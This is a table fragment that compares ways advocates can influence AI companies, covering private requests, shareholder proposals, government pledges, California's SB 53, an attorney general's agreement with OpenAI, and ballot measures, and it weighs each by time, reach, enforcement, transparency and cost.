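| Private request | Weeks or months, if the company answers | Usually one company, on any subject | Usually none, unless the company signs a contract | Only what one side releases | Staff time, and sometimes legal threats |
| Shareholder proposal | One vote a year | One listed company | Usually advisory | The proposal, the board's answer and the vote are public | At least $2,000 of stock held for three years, plus staff time |
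| Promise to a government | Months | Companies that choose to sign | None directly, though consumer law may apply | The text is usually public, but evidence of compliance is patchy | Little, but critics may have no part in the talks |
| State law | About a year for SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | Every company that meets the legal definition | Penalties and employees' lawsuits | The law is public, but some company reports are confidential | Long lobbying work, and for Encode a subpoena about it |
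| Attorney general's agreement | About a year for OpenAI | One company that needs the official's consent | The official can go to court | The talks are private and the main terms public | Research and letters, with no control over the terms |
| Ballot measure | Under a year, if it qualifies and passes | Every company the measure covers | The same as a law, but harder to amend | The text is public, but talks about it may be private | 546,651 signatures in 2026, plus a statewide campaign |
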